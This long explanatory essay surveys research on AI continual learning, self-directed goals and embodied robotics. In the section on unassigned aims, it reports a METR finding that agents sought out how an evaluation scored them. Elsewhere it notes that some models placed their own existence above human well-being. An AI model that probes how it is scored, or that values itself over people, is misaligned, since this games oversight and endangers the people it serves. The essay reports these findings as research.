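The researcher Nathan Lambert thinks continual learning is mostly a distraction. According to Transformer, he expects developers to get something "indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free" simply by continuing to scale up their systems. A model already learns from the text in its context window, which is the text it can take in at once. In early 2026, the longest windows held 1 to 2 million tokens. Software can also store many more documents and retrieve only those relevant to the current task.

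Patel raises the possibility that six months of work could go into the context window. Whether it would fit depends on what one records. The estimate below assumes 26 weeks of 40 hours, or 1,040 hours. It uses Patel's figures of 2,000 words an hour for speech and text and about a million tokens an hour for video, and converts words to tokens by a common rule of thumb of four tokens to three words. The last row comes from *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of office work on which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used 131 million tokens in 23 hours.

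| What goes into the record | Tokens per hour | Tokens in six months | Windows of 2 million tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words heard and read | 2,700 | 2.8 million | 1.4 |
| Continuous video | 1 million | 1 billion | 520 |
| All text an AI agent processes | 5.7 million | 5.9 billion | about 3,000 |

A transcript of everything an employee heard and read would therefore come close to fitting, but a video of their working life would be hundreds of times too long. The figure for the agent probably greatly overstates its experience, because agents often reprocess the same text at each step and work faster than people. Even so, an agent with a busy job would soon fill any context window available in early 2026.

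Memory is another obstacle. Patel calculates that in Llama 3 70B, an older open model, each token in the context takes up 320 kilobytes. At that rate, the six-month transcript would need almost 900 gigabytes for each user, over six times as much as the model's weights. Newer designs store context more compactly, and Patel doesn't think architecture is the main difficulty.

A model must also be able to use what is in its context. In tests by Behrouz and his colleagues, a language model with a standard design found a long identifying code 78% of the time when it was hidden in 4,000 tokens of text, but 41% when it was hidden in 16,000. The best commercial models do much better, and finding one hidden code is a crude test. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Patel that performance can fall when a model handles longer contexts than it was trained on.

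Human memory suggests that a complete record may not be desirable. We forget most conversations but keep a few lessons from them, and Patel mentions people with near-perfect recall of meaningless details who struggle with abstractions and metaphors. This supports selective notes as much as changing the weights, provided that a model can tell what will be worth remembering.

### Tests of learning from experience

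*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how much models gain from earlier work. In one of its six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory searches per question and earns more for using fewer. An agent that remembers the quirks of the database should need fewer searches on later questions. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and change formats, so the agent must also notice that some of its knowledge is out of date.

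The researchers ran each system twice, once with access to its earlier experience and once starting fresh on every question. They then calculated its gain:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{r_{\text{with}} - r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\text{max}} - r_{\text{fresh}}}$$

- *r* with the label "with" is the average reward when the system has its earlier experience.
- *r* with the label "fresh" is the average reward when it does not.
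- *r* with the label "max" is the highest possible average reward.

A system that scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, has gained 0.15 of the 0.60 it could have gained, or 25%. Measuring gain this way keeps a very capable system from getting credit for what it could already do.

The best result was almost exactly that, a gain of 25.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context. The same model gained 18.2% when it kept notes instead. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with its plain history but only 8.6% with a more elaborate system that maintained a playbook of lessons, and that system cost over three times as much. Agents often held on to early mistakes even after feedback showed their answers were wrong.

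These results suggest that existing note-taking systems can't replace a full record, although one system that automatically retrieved relevant memories did about as well as the plain history. The researchers didn't test any method that changes the weights, so the results don't show that doing so would work better. The results also cover only models from early 2026. A gain of 100% may be impossible for anyone, since the first answers in a task come before there is anything to learn from.

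The agent's figure in the table comes from a more recent exam, from October 2026, that is closer to real jobs. It has 120 tasks, each with five assignments that build on one another, and an agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. In one engineering task, the agent first lists the differences between two versions of a chip design, then uses that list to diagnose a fault, write repairs, check security and warn customers. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished 23.3% of the tasks, with one chance to revise after feedback.

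Across the 17 systems, the median pass rate was 62.5% for the first assignment and 8.3% for all five. That drop is about what one would expect without any learning, since a system with a constant 62.5% chance of passing each assignment would pass all five 9.5% of the time. But the later assignments have longer marking checklists, so agents may have learned something that made up for the extra difficulty. The exam's designers acknowledge that to measure the value of retained knowledge, they would have to compare agents with versions whose memory is wiped before each task.

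### Work that nobody can replay

Patel also argues in his June essay that training works best where a model can attempt the same task thousands of times, and that being able to check the result is not enough. Checking whether an online order went through is easy, yet models have improved more slowly at using computers than at programming. He thinks this is partly because a developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project, but can't send a thousand agents through Amazon's checkout without Amazon blocking them. Developers can build imitation websites for models to practise on, but so far this has taken a lot of work.

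Repetition helps a model discover which of its actions led to success. If 1,000 agents attempt the same programming task and the 50 that succeed all ran a certain test first, training can reinforce running the test. A company founder gets one attempt, and the result may take years. If the company succeeds, nobody can rerun the attempt with one decision changed to see whether that decision mattered.

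If Patel's argument is right, models will remain weaker at building businesses, winning elections and fighting court cases than at tasks they can practise using exact copies. The mathematical results of 2026 fit this prediction but don't test it, because a model can attempt a proof any number of times.

AI companies are betting that skills from repeatable tasks will carry over. An agent that has practised planning and recovering from errors in thousands of simulated settings might learn an unfamiliar business within a session. One result in *Continual Learning Bench* partly supports this. In a sales forecasting task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its history in context did clearly better from about the third forecast. But it learned almost nothing in a task on epidemiological studies, which contained misleading correlations, and real businesses are probably more like that task.

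People can't replay elections either, but they can learn from reading about past ones. A model is trained on far more political history than any campaign manager could read, which may partly make up for its lack of practice. A fair test of Patel's prediction would be to give a model and an experienced person the same real project, such as running a small shop for a year, and to repeat this in enough places to rule out luck.

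### Attempts to store experience in the weights

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an online essay, describes models as having two superb memories, the knowledge in their weights and the text in their context, with no way to move information between them. Several groups have tried to connect the two.

#### Self-generated training data

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own training data. Their method, SEAL, has the model read a passage and write out some of its implications. The researchers train a copy of the model on these implications, then ask it questions without showing it the passage. They use reinforcement learning to reward the model for writing training data that leads to better answers.

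The model, which had about 7 billion weights, answered 32.7% of questions correctly before it had seen the passages. Training on a passage itself raised this only to 33.5%. Adding implications that the model drew from the passage raised it to 39.7%. After reinforcement learning, the score rose to 47.0%, slightly higher than with material from the much larger GPT-4.1. Training a model to predict a text evidently does little to make the facts in it usable. The model did better when its training material restated the facts in different ways.

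SEAL did not prevent forgetting. When the researchers trained the model on one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually fell. They also tried the method on ARC puzzles, where a smaller model chose how to vary the examples and train on them. Its choices led to correct answers in 72.5% of attempts, up from 20% before reinforcement learning. But the test used only eight puzzles, which the researchers had chosen because the model could solve them with the right training.

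#### Layers that learn at different speeds

Behrouz and his colleagues, most of them at Google, tried to reduce forgetting by changing the network. In a standard language model, one part responds to every new token and forgets it when the session ends, while the weights that hold long-term knowledge never change after training. *Nested Learning* adds layers that update at rates between these extremes. Those that update often adapt quickly, while those that update rarely keep what they learn for longer. If a fast layer loses something, the model may be able to recover it from a slower one.

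Researchers adapted two existing models, with 3 billion and 8 billion weights, and taught them to sort text into categories that arrived in stages. One set of texts contained bank customers' questions, with 77 categories such as resetting a card's PIN. The adapted models were more accurate than the same models using only their context, and than two established methods of continual learning. However, on the hidden-code test, a related design called Hope fell from 73% at 4,000 tokens to 25% at 16,000, well below the standard design.

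Google's announcement, *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025), presents the approach as a way to "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting. The experiments support the claim of mitigation for some tasks. Testing whether the approach avoids forgetting completely would take much longer experiments, because sorting customers' questions is very different from working in a job for six months.

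#### Models that edit their own weights

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026), Fan, He and colleagues gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, its graded answers to practice math problems, and a programming tool. They disabled ordinary training, so the model had to decide which weights to change. In each session, it could run itself up to 20 times to compare its edited and unedited versions.

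In its best session, the model raised one setting by 0.5 in every layer of a certain type. This increased its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The original model often repeated itself until it reached the length limit, and the edited version did so less often. The improvement lasts and requires no extra computation per answer, but the edit mainly reduced repetition and gave the model no new knowledge of mathematics.

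The model withdrew its changes in five of the first eight sessions. Each of the three edits it submitted was better than the previous one, but every session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate as a worker's do. Smaller models in the same family failed completely. The one with 9 billion weights submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

The researchers also damaged a copy of the large model by filling eight rows of one table of weights with random numbers, which reduced its accuracy from 58.5% to zero. The undamaged model examined the copy, found the faulty table and limited its extreme values, which raised accuracy to 33%. It had also changed 19 undamaged tables, and accuracy rose to 55% when the researchers applied only its change to the faulty one. The diagnosis is impressive, but repairing a fault is different from learning through experience.

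#### Learning from a single session

Patel favours a method called on-policy self-distillation. After a long session, a model with the session in its context has information that the original model lacks. Developers run the original on similar tasks and adjust its weights so that its prediction of each word moves closer to that of the model with the session in context. The method needs no separate check on the result, and it can pass on what was learned in the session without making the original memorise the transcript.

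Learning from the little data one office provides may be harder than preventing forgetting. Patel's example of a product that already learns from use is Cursor's code-completion model, which handles over 400 million requests a day. But it uses all of them to learn the same thing, which edits programmers accept. An office produces far less data about its own habits. Sutton thinks that forgetting is "totally curable" with existing ideas, and Lampinen (2026) argues in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that the field spent years on the wrong problems.

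### The prediction for 2026

Amodei said in August 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, later predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. With less than a month of 2026 left, the published evidence is against that prediction. All 17 systems in October's exam had fixed weights, and in November Fan and his colleagues still described language models as trained once and then frozen. Their method and SEAL both change a model's weights, but neither has produced a model that gets steadily better at a job over months.

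Douglas didn't define "satisfying", and someone who expects context and notes to be enough could point to progress. For example, keeping a model's reasoning between requests greatly improved scores on ARC-AGI-3, though only within a single game. Companies may also have better methods they haven't published.

If developers do succeed, it will become harder to establish what a model can do. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference talk, warns that many methods of evaluating and aligning models assume that the model stays the same. A model that learned from each customer would soon exist in thousands of different versions. A test of one version would be weak evidence about the others, or about the same version six months later.

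## Whether today's agents set their own goals

A model that could keep learning for years would still need a goal. Agents already make many decisions for themselves, and they routinely choose subgoals that serve a stated goal. It is a bigger step to choose the goal itself when nobody has set one, and then to keep to it for a long time or drop it for a good reason.

### Choosing subgoals for a stated aim

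An agent that does a job badly may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to tell these apart. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its abilities toward a goal that someone has given it:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

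- *R* with the label "actual" is the model's average result on the task.
- *R* with the label "random" is the average result of acting at random.
- *R* with the label "full" is the average result the model would get if it used its abilities fully.

A model that scores 1 is doing its best, even if its best is poor.

In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two simulated blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the readings are typically off by several per cent, so it should take several and average them. The researchers also tested how well each model could measure by asking it only to estimate one block's height. They then simulated the towers it would build if it always measured that carefully. Suppose, with invented numbers, that random choice gives towers of 15 cm, careful measurement would give 17.5 cm, and the model's towers average 16.5 cm.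 Its goal-directedness is its actual gain over random choice divided by the gain from careful measurement, which is 1.5 ÷ 2.5, or 0.6.

All eight models took fewer measurements when measuring was only a step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still well short of what it could have built.

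The models nearly always chose the right subgoal, which was to measure before building, but they lacked persistence. A competing aim may explain this, since Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to give short answers and finish quickly. The experiment left out models that reason at length, because those models kept making up the environment's replies.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a later test in which an agent handled intermediate goals that it had to reach first well, but irrelevant objects that looked like goals still influenced its behaviour. Agents can therefore choose useful subgoals, though less reliably when such objects are present. In both experiments, people set the final goal.

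### What agents do without a task

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) tested six leading models of the time without assigning them a task. A program restarted the model each time it finished a reply and gave it that reply as a private note. The model could also store memories and send messages to a human operator. Its instructions included "You have no external task and can do what you want." Szeider ran each model three times, for ten cycles per run.

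In seven of the 18 runs, the model gave itself a project. OpenAI's o3, for example, studied how ants find food, then designed a search method in which simulated ants also mark bad routes. It worked out some of the mathematics, wrote a program and found four bugs by reading the code. It had no way to run the program, so it never tested the idea.

In four other runs, the models experimented on themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that it would begin its next cycle with a message to the operator, but it began by reading its own notes instead. In the remaining seven runs, the models philosophized about their own nature. No model asked for more abilities or tried to continue after its session ended.

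What the agents chose to do depended heavily on the model. All six runs of GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. Szeider thinks such tendencies probably come from training. The low randomness he set for the models' output may also explain part of the consistency. However, Grok 4 did something different in each run even with the randomness set to zero.

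The experiment shows that a model can pick a project and work on it for ten cycles. It is weaker evidence that the model took initiative, because Szeider's instructions in effect assigned exploration as a goal. They described the model as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose proactively what to explore. The harness also kept restarting the model whether or not it had anything to do.

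*Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) gave models less encouragement and more material. It used four imaginary workplaces, such as a hospital planning its ward cover and a city allocating a budget. Each was a set of files containing unfinished work, such as reviews awaiting a decision. Ten models received an open instruction such as "Do what you want." They read the files in 96.9% of runs, but produced a document or chose their own task in only 18.7%. When told to summarize the files, they produced something in 86.0% of runs, though they read the files in only half of the runs.

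Even 18.7% is too high an estimate of the useful work the models chose to do. The most productive one, a small open model called Apertus-8B, produced something in 90% of its open runs but wrote only boilerplate in more than half of them.

Both experiments included Claude Sonnet 4. In Szeider's, it stayed active for ten cycles and sent the operator an average of eight messages per run. In the experiment with workplace files, it typically read each file once, wrote one summary and stopped. A model's initiative evidently depends heavily on its instructions and harness.

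Doing nothing may also be good judgement. A temporary worker in a hospital office told "do what you want" would be right to ask before changing the rota. In 32.4% of the open runs, the models' output included a statement that they needed an instruction, but the harness had no way to request one. This could explain only part of the inactivity, because in about half of the runs the models wrote nothing.

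The ten models were also small or more than a year behind the best. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 only with the instruction "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing," and it worked on some of the unfinished business in 87% of runs, compared with about 3% for the other models. But in 35% of its runs, it wrote a file that contradicted the records. This suggests that initiative can increase quickly from one generation to the next, and that judgement may not improve as fast.

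In *OpenLife* (2026), researchers let agents run for longer and gave them access to the outside world. At first the agents mostly just reacted. As more joined, they reacted more to one another but still started little on their own. Some of this passivity was by design, since the software's original instructions included "You have no independent goals" and encouraged agents to stay silent when idle. The researchers removed the instructions against autonomy and later gave the agents a basic income of $15 a day.

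Training can have a similar effect. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) gave agents 100 steps to explore an environment without a task, and counted how many of its important places, objects and states they found. Open models explored little, and reinforcement learning on tasks could make them explore less. This makes sense if training rewards a model only for finishing its assigned task.

Developers can also build an agent to find work for itself. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes one that starts a session when its user has been away for half an hour and chooses tasks without further instructions, such as inspecting the system, writing reports and making tools. However, it chooses them through built-in routines and within limits that its designers set. Like an autotelic robot arm that picks which skill to practise, it selects its own tasks according to its designers' idea of what is worth doing.

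### Choosing what to explore, compared with people

In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) compared four models with 29,493 people on the game *Little Alchemy 2*. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine them to discover up to 720 elements. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work, so players have to judge which elements are worth trying.

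One strategy is to try the elements one has used least. Another is to look for elements likely to lead to many new ones. For instance, "human" leads to 83 new elements, while "alien" leads to one. People used both strategies, but three of the models relied almost entirely on the first. In 500 attempts, people discovered 42 elements on average, GPT-4o discovered 35, and the two Llama models discovered 25 and 9. OpenAI's o1, the only model that reasoned at length before answering, discovered 177 and favoured the second strategy even more than people did.

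The researchers looked inside the larger Llama model for an explanation. Signals for how often it had used an element were strongest in the network's second layer, and signals for how promising an element was were strongest in the 72nd. The model's choices best matched signals in the first layer, so it may have chosen an element before taking promise into account. Reasoning at length would give a model a chance to correct this. But guides to the game are easy to find online, and o1 may have already known some of the recipes.

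Players of *Little Alchemy 2* knew they were supposed to discover elements. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which players chose their own goals. In each of 144 rounds, a player picked one of six potions to brew, then guessed its recipe. Nobody got extra pay or credit for learning the recipes. A surprise test at the end covered all six potions and two new ones whose recipes players could work out from the others.

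The 175 human players gradually learned the recipes and then tended to rehearse them in turn. They brewed the right potion in 40% of rounds and correctly answered 64% of the test questions on the original six. GPT-5 and the open model Qwen3 32B did better than people during the game but clearly worse on the test. The models tended to find one recipe that worked and keep using it.

The researchers measured how widely each player spread their choices with a quantity called entropy:

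$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{6} p_i \ln p_i$$

Here *p* is the share of rounds in which the player chose a given potion. A player who always brews the same potion scores 0, and one who brews all six equally often scores 1.79. People averaged 1.67, close to the maximum, and most models scored lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the model most like people and did almost perfectly on the test of the original six potions, but it also spread its choices less widely than people did.

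Brewing a familiar potion again is sensible for anyone who wants to succeed in every round, so GPT-5's choices don't show that it had no aim. But three of the five models, including Gemini, tended to favour whichever potion came first on the list, even though the researchers had shuffled the order. People did not. A potion's place on a list is no reason to want it, so those choices are weak evidence of what the models found worth learning.

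GPT-5 used minimal reasoning in the main experiment. Asking models to think step by step improved their brewing and somewhat reduced the drop between game and test, but GPT-5's choice of potions hardly changed. The conclusions also held for the later GPT-5.4, which played the version made for people. Still, choosing among six potions is very different from a mathematician's choice of what to study for ten years, and the best models of late 2026 may choose differently.

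*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) argues that this kind of exploration should not be called curiosity, because models can discover useful information without learning from it. A child who finds out how magnets work usually asks different questions the next week. A model with fixed weights can change its later questions in this way only if its context or notes preserve what it found.

### Whether models have stable preferences

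To keep an aim, an agent has to go on preferring some outcomes to others. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 models on 500 imaginary outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model many pairs of outcomes and made it choose one from each pair. They repeated the questions with the options in the opposite order, then looked for a single scale of values that would explain the answers:

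$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

- *P* is the probability that the model chooses outcome *x* over outcome *y*.
- *μ* is the average value that the model places on an outcome.
- *σ*² is how much that value varies from one occasion to another.
- *Φ* converts the result into a probability, using the bell curve.

If two outcomes have average values of 2 and 1, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the first about 84% of the time. If its answers were haphazard, no set of values would predict them well.

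Larger models gave more decisive and consistent answers. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three options produced a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that the models have value systems "in a meaningful sense". Some of the values were disturbing, such as placing an AI's own existence above human well-being.

Other researchers doubt that the consistency is very deep. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites work by Rozen and colleagues, who found that models' values seem consistent or inconsistent depending on how one asks about them. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that models' stated preferences predict their actions much less well than preferences inferred from their choices under uncertainty.

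Models are also inconsistent when they judge what someone else wants. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) had six models estimate how much a person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotels. No single scale of values fitted the answers. This is only indirect evidence about the models' own preferences.

The most informative challenge comes from *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026), which tests whether these consistent answers affect anything else. Zhou and Ackerman first ranked the preferences of seven models by the same method, and the rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices that had not been used to build them. The models then wrote essays, grant summaries, accident reports and translations for an imaginary competition whose sponsor would pay for a particular outcome if the model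 won. Other models judged the entries without being told what was at stake.

If the preferences worked as goals, a model should write better when winning would bring about an outcome it strongly preferred. But the judges chose the entry written for the preferred outcome only 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The models were capable of better writing, since they produced the winning entry 76.8% of the time when urged to make an effort. They also wrote worse when the prize would go to a harmful cause, so what the sponsor would pay for did affect their writing.

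People also make little effort for some things they say they care about, so the experiment doesn't prove that the models lack real preferences. But psychologists define a goal partly by commitment, and the models showed no sign of commitment to the outcomes they ranked highest. Their consistent answers are therefore weak evidence that they have goals of their own.

Keeping an aim over time also depends on memory. The o3 model in Szeider's experiment stayed with its ant project because the harness passed its notes from one cycle to the next. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that most current systems don't maintain stable goals between interactions, and that agents tend to get distracted and drift during long ones.

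Persistence alone wouldn't show good judgement, because a sensible agent also gives up an aim that turns out to be pointless. Researchers could test for persistence and judgement by letting an agent choose a project and then interrupting it. An agent that could manage its own aims would drop its project if shown that someone had already finished the work, but would continue if offered a tempting but less valuable project.

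### Who set the goal in a biological discovery

Scientists often have to decide what is worth investigating, so research is a good place to look for goal-setting. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude agents had found a previously unknown system in viruses that infect bacteria. It resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026), the agents had "only high-level direction from our scientists".

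That direction included the choice of subject. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues chose reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, as a test case, according to *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. According to SMARTmania's Czech report, *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*, they also told the agents to look beside these enzymes for undescribed genes that might work with them. The instructions did not mention repeated DNA.

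About 950 agents searched a huge database for 21 hours and picked out some 3,500 candidates, then narrowed them to 20. During the search, one agent sent another to examine the DNA beside an unusual group of the enzymes. The second agent read the raw sequence and noticed a repeating pattern. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them, compared them with known systems and wrote a report for the scientists. The scientists confirmed the pattern in further work but did not establish what the system does.

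Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished research described essentially the same thing. He had shared some of it with Claude through a private account. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that Anthropic denied training the model on users' conversations. Mestre did not accuse the company of taking his work. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that he thought it more plausible that people had guided the search considerably more than "autonomous discovery" suggests.

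Outside scientists also described the agents' role differently. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London saw a real change, because the agents had to judge for themselves what was interesting. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and said AI is very good at "grunt work" under expert direction.

Both descriptions can be right. People decided to search for new systems and chose the family of enzymes, while the agents judged which of thousands of candidates deserved attention. If the report of the instructions is accurate, an agent also recognised the importance of a feature that nobody had told it to look for. This takes more than following a fixed procedure, and it uses some of the judgement needed to choose a research question. But the agent used that judgement to pursue an aim the scientists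 had set.

If Anthropic published the full instructions and the agents' records, outsiders could see how closely people had guided the search, though they still couldn't tell what the model had learned in training. A stronger test of goal-setting would give agents the database without naming an enzyme or even asking for a discovery. Biologists could then compare the questions the agents chose with those chosen by experienced researchers, without knowing which were which.

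### Aims that nobody assigned

In August 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found that agents in an evaluation had pursued an aim nobody had assigned, apparently to learn how the evaluation scored them. This may look like the agents setting their own goal.

Training offers a simpler explanation. A model often scores better if it finds out how a task is marked, so practice on many scored tasks could teach it to look for a marking scheme wherever there might be one. The aim nobody assigned the agents would then be a subgoal of scoring well, even though scoring well was not the purpose of the evaluation.

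An aim that comes from training can still be the agents' own, just as people's learned aims can be theirs. But this explanation casts doubt on whether the agents *chose* it. A student who has learned to care only about marks may go to great lengths to find out what will be in the exam without ever considering whether marks are worth caring about.

Developers could test this by training copies of one model with different amounts of scored practice, then giving them the same open-ended work. If copies with more practice showed more interest in the scoring, that interest would probably be a side effect of training. If the copies kept pursuing another aim that brought no reward, and could explain why they preferred it to the alternatives, the case for calling that goal-setting would be much stronger.

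## Whether a general intelligence must cope with unfamiliar physical settings

The agents in these experiments could work only with text, code and databases. Some researchers think success with these can't establish general intelligence, because a general intelligence would also cope with unfamiliar physical settings.

### Moravec's paradox and the house cat

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at intelligence tests and board games but not a one-year-old at seeing and moving. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox, and the contrast is sharper now. The Economist's *Robots will have a staggering economic impact* noted in November 2026 that AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis while robots still struggled to fold a bedsheet.

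Moravec's explanation was that evolution had hundreds of millions of years to refine sight and movement, but very little for abstract reasoning. LeCun and his co-authors give a similar account in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. This explains why robots are hard to build, but it doesn't show that an intelligence has to be able to control one.

Moravec also thought that conscious reasoning works only because this older knowledge of the physical world supports it. If so, a machine without such knowledge should reason badly. The results of 2026 are strong evidence that this is false in mathematics, but it could still be true of reasoning about physical things, such as why a car won't start.

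LeCun said in July 2026 that no robot was nearly as smart as a house cat, and that current methods fail on continuous, noisy data. Text is easier to predict because it comes in separate pieces. A language model can give a probability to each of the tens of thousands of tokens that might come next, but nobody could list every way the next second of a video might look. LeCun favours systems that predict only what matters in a scene and ignore the other details. Such a system might predict that a cup will fall off a table, but not the exact shape of the splash.

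A cat can jump onto a shelf it has never seen before. It can't do algebra, so physical skill is not enough for general intelligence, but LeCun argues that machines lack something even fairly simple minds have. Some robots in late 2026 can do chores in unfamiliar homes, so it is too strong to say that robots fail in such settings, but they are much less reliable than a cat.

LeCun and his co-authors also use the coffee test against Chen and his colleagues, to point out that language alone is not enough for intelligence and that people adapt well to unfamiliar places. But Stephen Hawking would have failed the test for most of his life. It requires several abilities, and he lacked only one of them.

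### Developing through a body, understanding the world and controlling a body

People who say that general intelligence requires a body may mean that a mind can develop only through a body, that it must understand physical situations, or that it must be able to control a body well. Each claim needs different evidence.

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies have built vacuum cleaners and factory robots, recalls an early version of the claim about development. In 1948 Alan Turing wrote that a sure way to make an intelligent machine would be to replace every part of a man with machinery and let the result roam the countryside, finding things out for itself. Turing decided this was too hard for the technology of the day. Researchers still expected that a machine would need some experience of the world to use language well, but Brooks accepts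 that language models became proficient without any.

A defender of the claim could say that the models rely on the experience of the people who wrote the text. This is probably right, but it means that a mind needs access to somebody's experience of the world, not that it needs a body of its own. People paralysed from birth also grow up intelligent, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem, because most of them can still see, hear and feel.

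Chen and his colleagues' example of Hawking works best against the claim about control. Critics usually reply that paralysed people still understand the physical world. Hawking could not lift a cup, but he knew what would happen if someone tipped it, and he could have told an assistant how to make coffee in a kitchen neither of them had seen. The critics are right, but in making this reply they give up the claim about control and defend the one about understanding.

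The claim about understanding is the most plausible of the three. Chen lists practical reasoning as part of general intelligence, and much of that reasoning concerns physical things. With or without hands, a machine that could not work out that a full cup must stay upright would lack something that nearly every adult has. Robot tests are relevant evidence, but a robot that drops a cup may still have understood what to do with it.

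### Whether dexterity depends on touch

Brooks's own argument is about control. He describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, and she fumbles repeatedly, drops matches, and takes about four times as long. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 pressure sensors, about 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. Other nerve endings register stretching and the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip.

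Brooks thinks machine learning succeeded with speech and images because engineers already knew how to capture the right signals. For example, telephone companies had spent decades working out which parts of a sound a listener needs. There is no comparable technology for recording a touch, sending it elsewhere and playing it back. When he wrote in 2025, Figure and Tesla were training humanoids on videos of people doing chores. A video shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press, so Brooks expected the robots to remain clumsy.

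His colleague Benjie Holson agreed, and proposed 15 everyday chores for robots in IEEE Spectrum's *Humanoid robot olympics*, including hanging up a shirt that starts with a sleeve inside out and cleaning peanut butter off their own hands. Holson thought each would push the limits of existing methods. Physical Intelligence's robots did 11 of the 15 within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. The robots had cameras but no force sensors, and Holson said he had "wildly underestimated" what a robot could do with vision and simple grippers.

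This is strong evidence that many dexterous tasks don't require a sense of touch, but much weaker evidence that the robots can handle new tasks. Holson explains that someone first does a chore hundreds of times by operating the robot remotely, and the developers then train a model on the recordings. The chore is therefore familiar by the time of the test, and in Chollet's terms the developers have "bought" the skill with training data. Brooks also complained that robots with humanlike hands do one task in a video and don't generalise well beyond it. The evidence weakens this complaint less than it weakens his argument about touch.

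### Familiar chores in unfamiliar homes

A robot can face a new place, new objects, a new task or a new body, and most tests change only one or two of these. In 2025, Physical Intelligence tested its π0.5 model in homes that were not in its training data, where its robots tidied kitchens and bedrooms. The company found that a robot trained in about 100 homes did almost as well in a new home as one that had trained in that home. The test changed the place and many of the objects but kept the chores and the robot's body the same.

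Figure's trials in 30 homes in September 2026 were similar. The robots succeeded in 56% of trials, and Market Business News adds that a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. Figure says that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved. 1X also plans to let owners of its home robot book a remote human supervisor for unfamiliar or complicated tasks, which suggests that it doesn't expect the robot to manage those alone.

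*π0.5* and Figure's trials both suggest that varied training makes a robot better at coping with new places, but it is less clear how far this extends. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes a robot from the company Fauna that could walk on almost every surface but tripped on an unusually rough carpet. The team responded by buying a lot of carpets. This was a sensible way to prepare the robot for carpets, but it did not make the robot better at coping with surfaces its designers had not thought of.

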